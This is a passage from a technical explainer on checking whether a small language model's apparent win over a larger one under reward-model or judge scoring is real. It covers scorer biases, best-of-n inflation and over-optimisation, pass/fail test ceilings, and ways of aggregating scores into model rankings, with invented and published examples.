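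The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. A judge with Llama's bias toward long answers would have favoured the 70B model's nine causes in the sourdough example, so a win for the three-sentence answer would be more credible because it came despite the bias. The same win would be much weaker evidence if the scorer were biased toward short answers.

If the smaller model's lead disappears after the rewrite, the lead came from how its answers were presented. The win can still be real if users prefer that presentation, as the baker might.

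### The question itself

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much a reward model's scores depend on the question. They used maths reward models, which are trained to estimate whether a solution is correct, not which answer people prefer. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter maths model wrote between 4 and 32 solutions per problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. The researchers then changed the reward model's input and had it rank the same solutions again.

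Deleting the question altogether changed the ranking least. Pairing the solutions with the wrong question changed it more, and deleting the first half of each solution changed it much more. In a related test on the scores themselves, replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores most, especially on grade-school word problems.

Removing the question hardly hurt selection either. Across four maths tests, the model's ordinary answers averaged 64.4% correct. Picking the best of 16 answers raised this to 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. But best-of-n selection gained only about two points in either case, so the 0.4-point difference is weak evidence of how much the question helped.

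Wrong questions and wrong numbers did disturb the reward model's scores, so these results don't prove that it ignores questions. A worked solution usually repeats the figures and states what it is solving for, so a reader could spot many mistakes without seeing the problem. It seems more likely that the reward model checks whether its input is consistent. It would then give a high score to a neat solution to a slightly different problem, at least when the question is missing. All the solutions in each ranking came from a single model, so the experiment doesn't measure how scoring without regard to the question affects a comparison between two models.

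One way to check a particular win is to delete the question and rescore both answers. If the small model still leads, its lead doesn't depend on what the user asked. A better test is to change the question so that the small model's answer becomes wrong and the large model's stays right. A reward model that tracks correctness should then score the large model's answer higher. Both tests rely on the gap between the two scores, because changing the question can shift both by the same arbitrary amount.

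### A scorer of different origin

A reward model may overrate answers from the same family as the language model it was trained from. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models trained from different language models. Those that started from Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of Qwen and of Tulu, a family of open models. The effect was small but statistically significant, and differences in answer quality can't explain it because every reward model ranked the same answers. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data also ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on another dataset did.

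*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures whether a reward model gives higher or lower scores to text that a particular language model would be unusually likely to write. This bias explained about 1% of the variation in the rankings on average, but between 4% and 16% for individual models. An average over many models can therefore hide a bias that matters when comparing two of them.

Some judges show similar preferences. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not favour their families. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, finds that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family after allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. Żatuchin's survey of earlier work includes two experiments with same-family advantages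 of 3 to 12 points. If 12 points means a win rate of 62% instead of 50%, that is about 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, as large as the constant bias in the previous section.

When a Llama-based reward model scores an 8B Llama above a 70B Qwen, a reward model from a third family should score the answers too. This check matters less if the two models being compared come from the same family, because much of any advantage the reward model gives that family cancels out.

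A second scorer can't reveal a bias that both scorers share, and shared biases may be stronger than a model's preference for text from its own family. In Laurito's data, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal would predict, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this interest, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier. Two scorers from different companies can therefore agree and both be wrong. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

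### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

The second scorer can also be more accurate than the reward model. A judge that reasons before it answers often is, but it is far slower because it may write over a thousand words or word fragments per comparison. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses such a judge only for comparisons unlike the reward model's training data.

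Their reward model takes the prompt and both answers together and returns one number for the preference between them. They chose this design because separate scores contain the arbitrary offset described in the first section. If several ordinary reward models give the same answer different scores, the differences may reflect uncertainty or only different offsets.

To measure uncertainty, they turn the reward model's internal state for a comparison into a list of numbers, $\phi$. After training, they compute a matrix $\Sigma$ that records which directions the training examples covered well. The uncertainty is

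$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. It is close to 1 for comparisons that resemble the training data and rises for unfamiliar ones. It doesn't measure how close the two answers are in quality. Two equally good answers to a familiar kind of question can have low uncertainty, and a stronger judge would have little to add there. The system divides the raw preference by $u$, and it sends the comparison to the judge if $u$ exceeds a threshold.

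The authors trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 comparisons and used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the judge. They tested the system on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons between right and wrong answers in different styles. In the Hard portion, style works against the right answer. As a baseline, they sent the judge the same number of comparisons, chosen at random.

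| Sent to the judge | All of RM-Bench: most uncertain | All of RM-Bench: random | Hard: most uncertain | Hard: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

When 44.1% of comparisons go to the judge, choosing them by uncertainty scores 4.8 points higher overall than choosing them at random, and 6.2 points higher on Hard. The judge takes longer over uncertain comparisons, so the run took 3,007 seconds, against 2,615 for random choice. Interpolating the random results to the same running time reduces the overall advantage to about 3.4 points. On RewardBench, an easier test, sending the most uncertain 24.1% took 540 seconds and reached 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and reached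 89.1%.

The Hard scores give reason to doubt a reward model's verdict when responses are mismatched in style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which the authors treat as a leading reward model, scores 46.6%, and the authors' own reward model scores 44.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Slides by Xu, Lu and colleagues report 74.4% for Qwen3-8B, a judge much smaller than DeepSeek-R1 but only 4.5 points behind it. Someone checking a few wins may therefore not need the most expensive judge, although the right choice depends on the queries.

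Uncertainty is only a rough guide to error; its correlation with accuracy was about −0.2 on both benchmarks. It also probably misses biases that the reward model learned from its training data, since an answer with familiar formatting can score too high without looking unusual. To check reversals, it makes sense to escalate the small model's narrow wins as well as the unfamiliar comparisons. Estimating the small model's total wins also requires escalating some of the large model's wins, because the small model's missed wins are among them.

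### Facts, tests and people

Checking outputs against a known answer or a working test avoids most scorer bias. An evaluator can compare a maths result with the solution, run code, or look up a date. But tests can also accept wrong answers, and may do so more often for one model than another. They also cover only part of what users want. For example, two programs can pass the same test even if one is much harder to understand.

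People should rate everything else, using fresh answers shown blind and in random order. A model judge can't fully replace them. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, Soumik's five judges agreed with the human label between 58% and 66% of the time, and the best combination of judge and instructions reached 71%. People also disagree with each other, so one rater's choice isn't enough to settle a close comparison.

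### Problems on which larger models do worse

Some reversals remain under an exact check. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave 29,386 questions about images to 19 models from four families, and compared each model with every larger one in its family on each type of question. They counted a reversal if the type had at least 20 questions and the number that only the smaller model got right exceeded the number that only the larger one got right by at least five. They found reversals in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%.

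McNemar's test was used to check whether chance could explain each reversal. It takes only the questions on which the two models disagree and computes how often a fair coin would favour the smaller model at least as strongly. Of the 375 cases, 133 passed at the 5% level without correction for the number of tests. This count alone is weak evidence, because up to about 520 of the 10,434 comparisons could pass by luck if the models in every pair were equally good. The strongest cases are much more convincing. On jigsaw puzzles, a 4B model from the Qwen3-VL family was right and its 32B relative wrong 44 times, while the opposite happened 11 times. A fair coin would favour the smaller model at least that strongly about once in 230,000 tries. Thirteen types of question produced reversals in at least three of the four families, which is also hard to explain by chance.

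The researchers checked the answer key by labelling 127 of the reversal questions themselves. They judged that the larger model was really wrong on 84% of them and that the rest were ambiguous or wrongly marked. GPT-5.4 labelled a larger sample and flagged only 2.6% as ambiguous or wrongly marked, so a model judge alone would have missed most such questions.

Reversals were rarer when the models differed more in size. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in each family with more than two sizes, the smaller model won 9 of 666 comparisons (1.4%). An 8B and a 70B model differ more in size than most of their pairs, so a rate closer to 1% than 4% may be a better starting guess for whole types of question. Reversals can be more common on single queries.

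Long-windedness can't explain these results, because the prompts asked for a short answer or just a letter. When both models were instead told to reason step by step, which made their answers longer, the smaller model's median advantage fell from eight questions to zero, although 96 of the 375 cases remained. The smaller model became less accurate in 251 cases, so the larger model's improvement accounts for only part of the change. Some of the fall is also to be expected when cases are picked for the size of their gap and then rerun with a different prompt.

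*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the opposite effect of length. Hakim gave 1,485 text problems to 31 models and found 115 (7.7%) on which models of up to 10 billion parameters were more accurate on average than models of 70 billion or more. Hakim then asked three small and four large models to answer these 115 problems briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and the small models' lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The small models fell behind on grade-school maths and on science questions, but their lead stayed at about 24 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

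These percentages are weaker evidence for real reversals than they appear. Each model answered each problem once, and Hakim ran the significance tests on problems already selected for a small-model lead, so the tests don't exclude chance. The paper's text mentions 11 large models, but its list contains only four with at least 70 billion parameters. With four, a single mistake moves the large models' accuracy on a problem by 25 points, close to the average gap of 28.4. Suppose the small models average 70% on every problem and each large model independently has an 80% chance of success. Two or more of the four would fail on 18% of problems, and all of those would look like reversals.

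On multiple-choice problems, the brief prompts also asked for a letter, while the ordinary prompts didn't. The marking program counted an answer as wrong if it found no clear choice, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from answers it could now read. Shorter answers probably do help large models on some easy problems, but a cleaner test would use new problems and ask for the same answer format in both conditions.

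*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varies how much each model reasons instead of comparing model sizes. More reasoning lowered accuracy on tasks built for the paper. On nine older tasks from a competition to find problems where larger models do worse, more reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. These findings and the mixed results on brevity suggest that the effect of length has to be tested on the kind of query in dispute.

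### One query from first score to verdict

In another invented example, a user asks, "How do I remove duplicates from a Python list but keep the order?" The 8B model answers with one sentence of explanation and one line of code that uses the list's items as dictionary keys. The 70B model gives three methods under headings and explains when each one fails. A reward model from the 8B model's own family scores the 8B model's answer 2.6 and the 70B model's answer 1.1.

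We first draw 32 new answers from each model and ignore the original two, which gives averages of 1.9 and 1.0. The lead has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.9, but its standard error is 0.21, so the remaining lead isn't luck. The shrinkage formula, with the error sizes from the previous section, gives a chance of about 51% that the 8B model is really better.

Next, we rewrite all 64 answers in plain text of similar length, and the lead drops to 0.4, so more than half of it came from presentation. The lead stays at 0.4 when we delete the question. It also stays at 0.4 when we add to the question that the list contains other lists, even though the 8B model's code now stops with an error because Python doesn't allow lists as dictionary keys. The remaining lead evidently doesn't depend on whether the code works.

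A reward model from another family puts the 70B model ahead by 0.1, which is within the noise. A reasoning judge that sees the answers in both orders rates the two models as tied. These results mean the original score is no longer evidence that the 8B model is better, but they don't show that its answers are worse.

So we run the code. On a list of words, it works in all 32 of the 8B model's answers and in 31 of the 70B model's. On a list of lists, it works in only 2 of the 8B model's answers and in 27 of the 70B model's. The user didn't say what the list contains. We ask 20 Python programmers to compare new answers without knowing which model wrote them, and 11 prefer the 8B model's. The 95% interval for the true share is 34% to 74%.

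We cannot tell whether the 8B model's win is real. If 16 of the 20 programmers had preferred its answers, we would call the win real, since an even split of opinion would produce a result that lopsided only about 1% of the time. If the user had mentioned a list of lists, we would call the win false based on the test. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 400 programmers, which is far too many for one question about Python. The cheaper model is a reasonable choice unless a failure on nested lists would be serious.

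## Comparing repeated samples from a small model with one answer from a large one

Best-of-n selection inflates the small model's score but not the score of the large model's single answer, so comparing the two scores favors the small model.

### Sixteen samples against one

In another invented example, the true quality of the small model's answers to a question follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The large model's answers have an average quality of 1.5. The scorer is not biased toward either model, but it adds an independent error with standard deviation 1 to every score.

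The small model's scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$. The highest of 16 draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores

$$1.414 \times 1.766 = 2.50.$$

The small model's selected answer scores 2.5 on average. Quality and reward-model error have equal variance here, so the shrinkage formula halves that score to give an expected true quality of 1.25. The large model's single answer averages 1.5 in both score and true quality. The small model is therefore ahead by 1.00 on score but behind by 0.25 in true quality.

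| Samples from the small model | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 37 | 3.01 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The small model overtakes the large one in score at five samples, but it needs 37 to overtake it in true quality. With an error-free scorer, it would need ten.

Individual comparisons are less one-sided than the averages. If the large model's answers also have a standard deviation of 1, the small model's highest-scoring sample of 16 outscores the large model's answer about 73% of the time and is truly better about 42% of the time.

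A second scorer can remove much of the inflation. If its errors are independent of the first scorer's, it will on average give the chosen answer the correct score of 1.25.

### Giving the large model more attempts

If the large model also gets 16 samples and its answers vary as much as the small model's, its chosen answer has a score of 4.00 and a quality of 2.75. The large model again leads by 1.5 in both score and quality. A large model whose answers vary less gains less from sampling. If its answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 in quality, its chosen answer from 16 samples has a quality of about 1.9, and the small model would match its quality only if both models took about 600 samples.

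A sample from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between models, samples and checks. By parameter count, one answer from a 70B model takes as much compute as 8.75 answers from an 8B model. Adjusted for answer length, the ratio is 7.8 on a set of maths problems and 10.7 on programming contests.

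At a compute ratio of 8.75, 16 small-model answers take nearly twice as much compute as one large-model answer, and 35 take as much as four. In the invented example, the best of 35 small-model answers is worth 1.49 and the best of four large-model answers is worth 2.23. The small model never catches up at equal compute in this example, because most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, which the large model also gets.

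The small model does win when the budget is too small for one large-model answer. In Iyengar's test with maths problems and a simulated checker, a budget equivalent to four 8B answers allowed three samples, which solved 36% of the problems. Always using the strongest model produced no submissions.

### The ceiling on pass/fail tests

Many coding and maths systems use a test that an answer either passes or fails. For one question, let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $\tau$ the share of right answers that pass, and $f$ the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that pass. One attempt passes with probability

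$$s = \tau p + f(1 - p).$$

Suppose the system keeps sampling until an answer passes, up to $N$ attempts. It returns a right answer on attempt $k$ if the first $k - 1$ attempts fail the test and the next is right and passes. Adding up these chances gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-s)^{k-1}\,\tau p = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds if the system draws all $N$ answers and picks a passing one at random. The part in brackets approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $\tau p / s$ is the share of passing answers that are right. More sampling doesn't change this share, so it is the upper limit on accuracy for that question.

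Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this ceiling to challenge the hope that weak models could match strong ones by resampling. They tested models on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original unit tests, then used the larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge which were correct. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code model, wrote a program that also cuts off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite.

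The researchers sampled at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, and found that weaker models' programs that passed the tests were more often wrong. For many of the weaker models, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, a gap that no number of samples can close. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the argument doesn't depend on which models are compared.

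Resampling also gets riskier with each failed attempt. Stroebl and colleagues use a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval+, with two kinds of exercise. Llama gets easy exercises (58% of the total) right 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. Every correct program passes the tests, and so does a quarter of the wrong ones. From these figures we can calculate what happens on each attempt when all the earlier ones have failed the tests.

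| Attempt | Right, and passes | Wrong, but passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right, because most of the exercises still unsolved are hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should give up after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the system shouldn't try at all. In the researchers' measured results for four Llama and Code Llama models, five attempts or fewer were best when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good.

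The larger test suites can also misjudge programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one of them, only about half of the programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed stricter ones were actually wrong. Stroebl and colleagues removed exercises with obvious faults, but note that many exercises don't specify how to handle unusual inputs. The true ceilings may therefore be somewhat higher than the measured ones.

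### Whose wrong answers pass more often

Iyengar seems to find the opposite pattern. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the false positive rate rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. The models rank in almost the same order by this rate as by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For ten models on MBPP, the correlation is 0.95.

Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues but calculates a different rate. Iyengar divides the number of wrong programs that pass by the number of all wrong programs, whereas Stroebl and colleagues divide it by the number of all passing programs. The results can't contradict each other, because Iyengar used the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released.

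An invented example with 1,000 answers from each of two models shows how both patterns arise. All right answers pass.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 30% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 18 | 60 |
| All answers that pass | 118 | 860 |
| Share of passing answers that are wrong | 15% | 7% |

A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, so a larger share of them pass the test. The weak model's passing answers are still less reliable because it makes so many more mistakes.

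If all questions are equally hard, the figures in the table give the weak model a ceiling of 85%, which beats the strong model's 80% on a single attempt. But the figures would be the same if the weak model were right half the time on a fifth of the questions and never on the rest. With unlimited sampling, it would then get 98% of the easier questions right, and a wrong answer would eventually pass on all the others, so its ceiling would be about 20%.

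Real questions also vary a great deal in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in Iyengar's maths set 27% of the time on average. If every problem were that hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of problems. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Calculating the ceiling for each question and then taking the average avoids this overestimate.

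### Thresholds and votes

A reward model can serve as a pass/fail test that accepts every answer scoring above some threshold. Iyengar tried this with 19 reward models on answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to 500 maths problems. With one threshold for both language models, the 70B model's wrong answers passed more often than the 8B model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each language model so that 90% of its right answers passed. The 70B model's wrong answers then passed more often under only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce.

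The reward models apparently scored the 70B model's answers higher in general, whether right or wrong. This error favours the large model, so a shared threshold could hide some of the small model's real wins. Setting separate thresholds requires already marked answers from each model, and unit tests have no threshold to adjust. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from only two language models of one family.

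Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for a checker that works without a reference answer. It rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A checker's error rates, like bias estimates, therefore don't carry over from one model to another.

Asking more judges doesn't always help. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar compared one judge call with a majority vote of nine calls, each to a judge picked at random from eight. On the 500 maths problems, the vote raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Final accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions,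 the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

### Why accuracy can fall as n grows

In the opening example, drawing more samples always improves the chosen answer, but by less and less. Real reward models can do worse if their highest scores are the least reliable, as with the absurd scores considered earlier.

Suppose 70% of a model's answers get an ordinary score, 29% a high score and 1% an extreme score. The shares of right answers in these groups are 30%, 66% and 10%. The extreme group might consist of long, confident answers in a format that the reward model badly overrates. Best-of-n picks from the highest group that appears among the $n$ samples, so its accuracy is

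$$P_n = 0.30\,(0.7^n) + 0.66\,(0.99^n - 0.7^n) + 0.10\,(1 - 0.99^n).$$

| Samples, $n$ | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 16 | 58% |
| 64 | 39% |
| 256 | 14% |

Selecting from a few samples mostly avoids the ordinary answers, but selecting from hundreds nearly always finds an extreme one. The resulting decline in accuracy is called over-optimisation, and someone who tested only up to $n = 8$ would miss it. Gupta and Joshi cite theoretical work that reaches the same conclusion: measuring a scorer's accuracy with few samples can't predict its accuracy with many.

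Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed the same rise and fall. They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used the OASST reward model to select one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

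Choosing the answer with the highest score also works better on some tasks than on others. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on the 500 maths problems, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

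### Soft best-of-n

One remedy is to favour high scores without always taking the highest. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a method called soft best-of-n. The system samples $n$ answers and scores them as usual. It then converts each score to a percentile between 0 and 1, based on how the model's answers to that prompt normally score. Finally, it draws one answer at random, choosing answer $i$ with probability

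$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is the percentile. If $\beta$ is zero, all the answers are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With $\beta = 8$ and four answers at percentiles 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20, the probabilities are 56%, 41%, 2.5% and 0.1%.

The benefit is clearest for rare answers that the reward model scores far too high. Suppose one in every thousand of a model's answers is of this kind, and the reward model always ranks it top. Ordinary best-of-n with 512 samples returns such an answer 40% of the time. Soft best-of-n with $\beta = 8$ returns one about 0.8% of the time, because it makes a top-scoring answer at most about eight times as likely as in a single sample, however many samples are taken. But its chosen answer averages only about the 88th percentile of reward-model score, while ordinary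 best-of-512 averages above the 99th.

The theoretical bounds in the paper favour ordinary best-of-n over soft best-of-n when the reward model's scores are accurate. Aminian and colleagues tested both methods on prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a 1-billion-parameter model, using a judge's ratings as the truth. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large $n$, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. The best $\beta$ depends on how accurate the reward model is, so finding it requires some trusted labels.

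### A penalty on atypical answers

Yu and colleagues keep the rule of choosing the highest score but first subtract a penalty from answers that look unusual. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the language model to a set of training prompts. Nobody has to label them.
2. Run these answers through the reward model and record its internal state at one layer.
3. Train a small network to predict that state from the prompt and the answer.
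4. For each new candidate, measure the network's squared prediction error, $\alpha(x, y)$. It tends to be small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unusual ones.
5. Put the scores and the errors on a common scale, and choose the answer with the highest $r(x, y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x, y)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K prompts and tested it on three sets of problems. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

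| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

At $n = 512$, the penalty raises accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 points. Accuracy still falls slightly from its peak, so the penalty doesn't stop over-optimisation entirely. On the two harder tests, using the reward model's scores gave worse results than ignoring them and picking the most typical answer.

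The prediction network shouldn't be too accurate. A larger one halved the prediction error but lowered peak accuracy on GSM8K from 82.7% to 80.3%, probably because it could also predict unusual answers.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In the paper's two examples, the penalty demotes a wrong answer that doesn't follow the required format and promotes a correct one that does. A simple format check might achieve part of the gain with less computation.

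The penalty is suited to choosing among one model's answers, but it could distort a comparison between two models. A network trained on the small model's answers may penalize the large model's answers for being unlike its training data. Once the system has chosen a small-model answer, a different scorer should compare it with the large model's answer.

### Predicting selection losses from accuracy

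People often choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, which is how often it prefers the better of two answers. Wen and colleagues tested how well this accuracy predicts best-of-n results, using their ten reward models with different shares of flipped labels. For each reward model, they divided the true improvement from selecting answers with it by the improvement from selecting with the reward model they treated as the truth.

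Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio (0.66 on Kendall's measure, which compares how the two rankings order each pair of reward models). The ordinary correlation was also 0.75, so accuracy explained a little over half of the variation in the ratio. This was a favourable setting because all ten reward models started from the same language model. Reward models from different developers differ in much more than their labels, so accuracy may predict the ratio less well for them.

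The topic of the benchmark also matters. Accuracy on maths questions correlated at 0.61 with selection results on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety questions. Collecting more answers per prompt reliably helped, but using test answers from the same model that would later generate the candidates did not.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study training a language model on reward scores instead of selecting answers with them. They prove, for a simplified model, that wrong scores on very improbable answers hardly affect a limited amount of training. Such errors can still affect best-of-$n$ selection, because a large enough sample will contain the improbable answers. Their accuracy measures, which weight errors by the harm they do in training, usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, although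 the correlation could still be weak. A measure designed for training may also be unsuitable for choosing a best-of-$n$ scorer. The most direct test is to run the selection at the intended $n$ and check a sample of the chosen answers.

### A 1B model against a 405B model

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* that small models can outperform much larger ones. They compared small Llama models, guided by process reward models that score a solution step by step, with Llama-3.1-405B answering once. Several of these reward models had at least 7 billion parameters, so the 1B model had help from a larger model.

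The researchers marked the final answers against known solutions, so the small model's win reflects correct answers and not just high reward scores. The 1B model, with a budget of 512 samples per problem, solved 72.2% of MATH-500, and the 405B model solved 71.4%. The difference is four problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. On the 30 harder problems of the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, the 1B model solved three and the 405B model solved seven. A 3B model did better than the 405B model on both tests, which is stronger evidence that search can make up for size in maths. These results don't show how the 405B model would have done with the same search and scorer.

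## Ranking models by reward scores or judge verdicts

Most queries have no known correct answer to grade against. To rank models on these queries, people usually have a reward model or a judge rate each model's answers to hundreds or thousands of them, then average the results. Averaging removes much of the error that makes a single comparison unreliable, but it doesn't remove bias towards one model.

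In the earlier example, the large model leads by 1 point on average, so a scorer that adds 0.5 to every small-model answer halves the lead without changing the order. With two closer models, where the large one truly leads by only 0.3, the same bias makes the small model appear to lead by 0.2 on average. The measured gap on a single query still has a standard deviation of 1.80.

| Queries | Standard error of the average gap | Chance that the wrong model ranks first |
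|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | over 99.9% |

Adding more queries makes the wrong ranking more certain. With 10,000 queries, the small model's measured lead would be about 0.20 ± 0.04. That margin of error covers only random variation in the choice of queries and answers. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) criticises the common practice of reporting such margins as if the judge were perfectly accurate.

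Ranking models over many queries largely cancels the scorer's errors on individual queries, because some favour the small model and others count against it. Scoring more answers to the same query can't remove these errors.

### Mean reward and win rate

A model's mean reward is the average score of its answers. Its win rate is the share of queries on which it outscores its opponent. The two measures can rank the same models differently, as three invented queries show.

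| Query | Small model's score | Large model's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Small |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Small |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | Large |
| Mean | 0.17 | 1.00 | Large |

The small model wins two queries out of three, but the large model's mean reward is 0.83 higher. The win rate counts a lead of 0.2 the same as a lead of 3, whereas a single wide gap can decide the mean. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps imply that 55%, 57% and 5% of raters would prefer the small model's answers on the three queries. The average is 39%, so a ranking by rater votes would also put the large model first.

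Random error averages out of the mean reward but not out of the win rate, because it makes the measured winner nearly random when the gap is narrow and rarely changes it when the gap is wide. Suppose the three gaps above are the true ones, thousands of queries follow the same pattern, and each measured gap has a random error with standard deviation 1.5. The small model's true win rate would be 67%, but its measured win rate would be about 39%, and adding more queries would not correct the difference.

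A few extreme scores can dominate mean reward, and those scores may be the least reliable. When the two measures disagree, someone should read the answers with the widest gaps first.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of averaging scores on real models. The study rated 63 models' answers to 500 difficult prompts with 48 scorers: eight reward models, and ten language models that each used four different judging prompts. It compared the resulting rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. It measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

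The reward model ArmoRM reached 0.80 by mean reward and 0.76 by win rate, so it put about 10% and 12% of pairs in the wrong order, respectively. The averaging method had no significant effect across the judges overall, but it made a large difference for Mistral Large when scored by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was good. That judge reached 0.73 by mean and 0.42 by win rate. These probabilities tend to be very close to 0 or 1, so tiny differences probably decided many of the wins.

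How judges were asked to grade answers also affected the rankings. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. But most of the judges that Gera and colleagues tested ranked models better when they graded each answer on its own than when they compared it with an answer from a fixed reference model.

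### When errors on single items cancel

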